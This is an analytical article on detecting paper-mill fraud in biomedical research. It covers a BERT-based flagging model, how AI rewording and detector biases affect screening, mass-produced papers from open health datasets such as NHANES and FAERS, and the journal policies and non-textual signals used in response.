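A second, independent check greatly changes the odds that a flagged paper came from a mill. Suppose a publisher examines the images, sequences and cell lines in 1,000 flagged papers, 700 of them from mills, and finds a serious fault in 60% of the mill articles and 5% of the genuine papers. Both percentages are assumptions. Of the 435 papers with a fault, 420 (97%) would be from mills. About half of the other 565 would be genuine, but the publisher would have no fair way to tell which.

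A publisher's response to a flag should therefore depend on how much it could harm an innocent author. A private request for raw data takes an honest author a few hours, so a flag seems a good enough reason to make one. An expression of concern or a retraction can end a career, so the publisher should first find something wrong in the paper itself. Failure to produce old data should not count as proof, since a laboratory may have legitimately discarded its records from 2012. Publishers could reasonably start with recent papers, whose authors should still have their files.

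Checking Springer Nature's 40,293 flagged papers would be a large but not impossible task. If a first check took one person a day, a team of 100 would need a little under two years. Waiting for authors and universities to reply would take longer, as the *Nature* case suggests, but the publisher would have little to do for most of that time.

Publishers would also have to avoid treating nationality as a ground for suspicion. If they asked only about flagged papers, about two thirds of the requests would go to authors in China, and tens of thousands of those papers could be honest work. Sending the same request about a random sample of unflagged papers from every country would spread the burden a little and help publishers measure how often the model is wrong about Chinese authors.

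## Generative AI and the future of text-based detection

Publishers can use flags this way only as long as the model can recognise what mills produce. Scancar and colleagues trained it mainly on articles from 2013 to 2023, most of which the mills must have written without generative AI such as ChatGPT. With such software, a mill can give every manuscript new wording at almost no cost. Honest authors use the same software to improve their English, so their abstracts and the mills' may come to sound alike.

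The model learned to associate stock sentences such as "The role of miR-X in gastric cancer remains unclear" with paper mills. If software words the same idea differently in each manuscript, the model has less repetition to learn from. Rewording may not fully prevent detection, though, because BERT represents a sentence's meaning as well as its exact words, and any paraphrase will still be about a little-studied molecule in gastric cancer. The subject is probably the part of the signal least affected by rewording, but it is also the part most likely to get an honest paper flagged.

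AI-polished English may look more like the controls from *Cell* and the Nordic countries. If so, the model would wrongly flag fewer papers by Chinese doctors who use ChatGPT, but it would also miss more mill articles. But if someone retrained the model on AI-written mill articles and kept the old controls, it could learn to treat polished English as a sign of a paper mill and wrongly flag more honest authors' work.

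### How much of the literature shows AI writing

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed 1,194,287 open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They tracked 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", that had become much more common since ChatGPT's release. For each word, they extended the trend from 2018 to 2022 to estimate how many papers would contain it if nobody used AI. The gap between that expected share and the observed one gives a minimum for AI use:

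minimum AI share = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. This means at least 25% of abstracts (0.17 ÷ 0.67) must have had help from AI. Counting a single word misses every AI-assisted abstract that doesn't contain it, so the team repeated the calculation with sets of words and used the highest reliable result.

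| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Whole paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

These figures include papers in which AI only tidied up the English, and most of the authors were presumably honest. The estimates become less certain each year, because people pick up the words that AI uses often or start to avoid them. They are consistent with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI to help with writing.

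Use of generative AI varies a lot by country. In 2025 the estimate for whole papers was 82% in China and 28% in the United Kingdom. Before 2023 the marker words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, but by 2025 the difference had almost disappeared. This leaves less signal for a model that relies on differences in style between groups of authors.

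The slight fall in flags after 2022 is weak evidence of how AI rewriting affects detection, because the BMJ screen stopped at the end of 2024, before most abstracts showed signs of AI. If AI rewriting hid a mill article completely, and mills used it as often as other authors and kept their output constant, the number of mill articles the model caught would have fallen by about 9% in 2023 and 31% in 2024. Scancar and colleagues report only a slight decline. Either rewriting did not fully hide mill articles, or mills were slow to adopt it, or they produced enough extra papers to make up for those the model missed.

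Researchers would learn more from a direct test. They could have a language model reword a few hundred retracted paper-mill articles and as many genuine abstracts from before 2022, then measure how far each group's scores moved.

### How well detectors recognise AI text

Looking for AI writing would be a poor way to find mill articles, even with a perfect detector. If 10% of cancer papers came from mills and every mill used AI, the detector would flag 68% of abstracts, based on the December 2025 figure. Only about 15% of the flagged papers would be from mills.

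Both detectors and people make mistakes. *Confidence without consensus?*, a 2026 study of abstracts in urology, describes earlier results ranging from fairly good recognition to near-total failure. In one study of ear, nose and throat research, readers were right 44.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing if half the abstracts were AI-written.

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 test of seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students. One detector labelled nearly 98% of the essays as AI-written, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), while the detectors rarely misjudged native speakers. Many detectors measure how predictable each word is, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. But the effect depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less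 predictable essays than native speakers did.

Newer work suggests that the choice of detector matters a great deal. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free detectors on 104,752 documents that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. Hardly any of these could have been AI-written, so nearly every positive result was a false alarm. They also tested the versions that human editors had corrected. The table shows six of the detectors.

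| Detector | False alarms, original text | False alarms, edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The highest rates are probably partly due to the method, since the team used the same cut-off for every detector and did not tune any of them. The study also included no AI-written texts, so the low rates don't show that a detector can recognise them. A program that never flagged anything would score 0%. Only about half of the service's documents were academic manuscripts, and many of the rest were application essays.

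Commercial detectors may do better. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that in one audit, free systems misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI-written, while one commercial system still worked with false alarms limited to 0.5%. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector, found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words. This finding offers little reassurance for screening abstracts, because the median abstract in Holzwarth's collection has 255 words.

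Even a good detector goes out of date. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that detection collapses when authors switch to a new generation of language models. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) finds that the old telltale words are fading, and notes that its word counts cannot distinguish wider use of AI from AI that is harder to detect.

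### Mass production from open health datasets

Generative AI has also changed what a mill can sell. NHANES, a large US survey of health and nutrition, is free to download and contains hundreds of measurements that an author can pair with a disease. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (2025), Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, including Adrian Barnett, looked for NHANES papers that repeated one another by testing the same link in the same population with only small changes, such as different survey years.

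They found 411 such papers published between January 2021 and July 2025. The annual count rose roughly 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. In one year, six papers reported on the same link between a diet and lifestyle score and chronic kidney disease. Five journals published 44% of the 411, and some published the same pairing more than once.

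The team also used language models to turn published papers into three test manuscripts and ran them through iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that major publishers use. All three scored below the levels that usually worry an editor. Each manuscript took about two hours to produce, mostly because people had to correct the models' errors, and newer models would presumably need less help. Three manuscripts are a small sample, and Maupin and colleagues do not suggest that these would have got past a careful editor or reviewer.

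The 411 papers also don't prove that mills were responsible. There was nothing wrong with the first paper on each link, and two groups can have the same idea independently. Researchers may also use AI to publish quickly in fields they don't understand. Maupin and colleagues nevertheless see no plausible explanation for the overall surge except hidden common authorship, in which one supplier sells similar papers to different customers. This conclusion seems too strong, because they also say they cannot distinguish mills from individuals using AI.

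Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, attribute the surge to a production chain in which open datasets supply the numbers, ready-made machine-learning programs analyse them, cheap computing speeds up the analysis, and generative AI writes the text. Each of these removes a step that used to slow paper mills down. The data are real and the statistics often appropriate, so there are no copied images or wrong gene sequences to find.

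The findings can still be false. Maupin's search lists contained 217 exposures and 162 outcomes, enough for 35,154 different papers that each test one exposure against one outcome. If none of these pairs were really linked, about 1,750 would still pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance by chance, and an author could publish only those.

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 other datasets and found the same pattern in nine, with unusually fast growth in the number of papers using them and increasingly formulaic titles. Papers that used the nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than the earlier trend predicted. Some of the excess may be legitimate, since UK Biobank, one of the nine, released new data during the period.

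The surge seems to have had little effect on the use of the main cancer datasets. The number of papers using SEER, the US cancer registry programme, rose by only about 10% between 2022 and 2025, and the number using the Cancer Genome Atlas fell by about 20%. But cancer papers can also use general datasets such as NHANES, and the BMJ model would be poorly suited to detecting those papers because it seems to be weak in epidemiology.

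### Journals that reject dataset papers

Two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, responded in 2025 by automatically rejecting most papers based on public health datasets. According to DocCheck's *Demokratisierung der Wissenschaft oder Beibehaltung exzellenter Standards*, PLOS makes an exception for authors who have done extra work to show their results are robust. PLOS describes its policy more mildly, as a set of common standards for the research question and the age of the data. Rumi Chunara, a researcher at New York University who sometimes uses such data, considers the policies reasonable, according to NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*.

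The rules have had a large effect on papers that use FAERS, a US database of suspected drug side effects. *Frontiers in Pharmacology* rejected 739 of them after July 2024 and published nine after it tightened its guidelines in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 such papers in 2024, nearly 60% of its output, and stopped considering uninvited ones in July 2025.

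A blanket ban can also exclude useful research. A FAERS-type analysis once linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer, and the drug's label changed after further studies supported the link. A Chinese researcher who publishes FAERS studies argued in a comment on the article that journals should instead demand a clear question and a sound design. That would be fairer, but someone would have to read every manuscript, and the publisher of *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* said that extra staff for the first round of checks had not been enough.

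Mills can also move to another dataset. CDC WONDER, a US collection that includes death records, appeared in 88 papers in 2021 and 1,223 in 2025. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues suggest in *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns* that restrictions elsewhere may have helped push mills towards CDC WONDER.

Spick and colleagues would restrict access to some datasets and require researchers to register their analyses in advance. Registration alone would be easy to evade when the data are already public, because an author could run the analysis before registering it. Controlled access would make this harder, since the data's owner would know who had requested which data. But it would also slow down honest researchers, and Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices*, point out that open data was supposed to protect against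 fraud.

### Signals that do not depend on wording

If wording becomes less useful for detecting paper-mill articles, journals will need evidence that a mill can't change by rewriting a sentence. Four kinds are already in use or under study. The costs in the table are estimates based on how each check works.

| Signal | Cost to a mill of faking it | Cost to a journal of checking it |
|---|---|---|
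| Reagent identity | Minutes per sequence, using free databases | Low for sequences in the main text, hours of work for long supplementary lists |
| Raw data and its origin | High for laboratory studies, almost nothing for open datasets | Expert staff, and weeks of waiting for authors and hospitals |
| Author networks | Lost sales if it stops grouping strangers together | Low with a public database of authors, higher to investigate each case |
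| Citation patterns | Lost income if it stops selling citations | Low once the journal has a list of suspect papers |

Reagent checks have worked well because mills carelessly included wrong sequences, even though correct ones are not hard to find. A mill could defeat the simplest version of the check by looking up each sequence before submitting. It could not do this for papers it has already published, so the method should remain useful for the older literature.

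Raw data are much harder to invent. For a laboratory study, a mill would need original image files, instrument readings and records that agree with one another and with the paper. Generative AI will make some of these easier to produce, but it cannot as easily supply confirmation from someone outside the mill, such as the hospital that approved the study or the company that sold the cells. The origin of the data is therefore probably the strongest of the four signals, but it is also the slowest to check.

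A journal could start with the results tables, which are already in the manuscript. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a program that checks such tables for statistical signs of AI fabrication. Its developers evaluate it as a screening tool because false accusations are harmful. If a paper is based on an open dataset, the journal can download the data and repeat the analysis, but a correctly calculated result may still be due to chance.

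The CDC WONDER papers show what author networks can reveal. The typical number of authors per paper rose from two to eight, although the analyses were simple and the data were free. Maupin and colleagues found that the papers in a random sample of 40 used the same statistical method and had almost identical paragraphs on limitations, but had completely different authors. Before 2023, only 0.7% of US authors had published with someone from Pakistan or India. Since then, 52.7% have published with someone from Pakistan.

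Paper mills sell authorship to people who don't know one another, so they can't easily hide the co-authorship patterns that result. But these patterns don't always indicate fraud. Maupin and colleagues suggest that some of the papers may come from training courses in which junior doctors all follow the same template. Young researchers also have few earlier co-authors, so a check that treats new collaborations as suspicious would mostly affect them.

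Citations are useful for a similar reason. Scancar and colleagues note that mills often cite their own papers, possibly as a service that clients pay for. A mill that stopped could lose that income. But a journal needs a reliable list of suspect papers to check a manuscript's references against, and if that list comes from the BMJ model, the check still depends on wording.

Journals can combine several signals. STM (2025) reports that its Integrity Hub combines 15 tools and screens 125,000 papers a month, of which publishers stop about 1,000 (0.8%) for suspected mill activity. The lowest share of suspect submissions in the 2022 report by COPE and STM was 2%, which would be 2,500 papers a month. The two figures cover different journals, but they suggest that many mill manuscripts still get through.

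### Whether retraining can keep up

Scancar and colleagues expect mills to adapt, and propose updating the model with newly confirmed mill articles and perhaps full texts. The best argument for this plan is that mass production always involves some repetition. AI can vary the sentences, but a mill that also designed a new study for every customer would lose much of its cost advantage. The word "trends" appeared in 20% of titles of CDC WONDER papers in 2022 and 69% in 2025, after AI writing tools had become common. A retrained model could learn such patterns of study design.

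Detectors can also gain a lot from specialising in one field. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector built for mathematical papers that scores 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It distinguishes AI writing from human writing, which is easier than distinguishing paper mills from honest authors when both use AI.

New training examples could come from the manuscripts that publishers stop through the STM hub. If publishers shared these, they would have about 12,000 a year across all fields, more than five times the 2,202 retracted articles that Scancar and colleagues started with. Staff would have to confirm each case independently, or the new model would learn the old tools' mistakes. They would also need new control papers from honest authors who use AI.

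The opposing forecast is that text screening will be useful mainly for older papers. Retractions are slow, so the most common publication year among the mill articles that the BMJ team collected in 2025 was 2022. AI companies release several generations of models in three years, and each new one may make the patterns a detector has learned obsolete. The dataset papers may never be retracted in large numbers. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist in Grenoble who studies the FAERS surge, told Retraction Watch that such papers are hard to retract for fraud "because there is no fraud". Only two had been retracted by September 2025.

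Older papers don't have these problems, because a mill can't reword an abstract that has been in PubMed since 2016, and almost nobody used ChatGPT-style software then. Editors also have more time to investigate a published paper than a new submission. Every confirmed case would improve the next version of the model.

The second forecast looks more likely for a program that reads only titles and abstracts. Retraining is more likely to work at publishers that can add full texts and their own recently rejected manuscripts, because they can collect examples in weeks instead of years. Nobody outside the mills knows how often they change their methods, so it is unclear whether that is fast enough.
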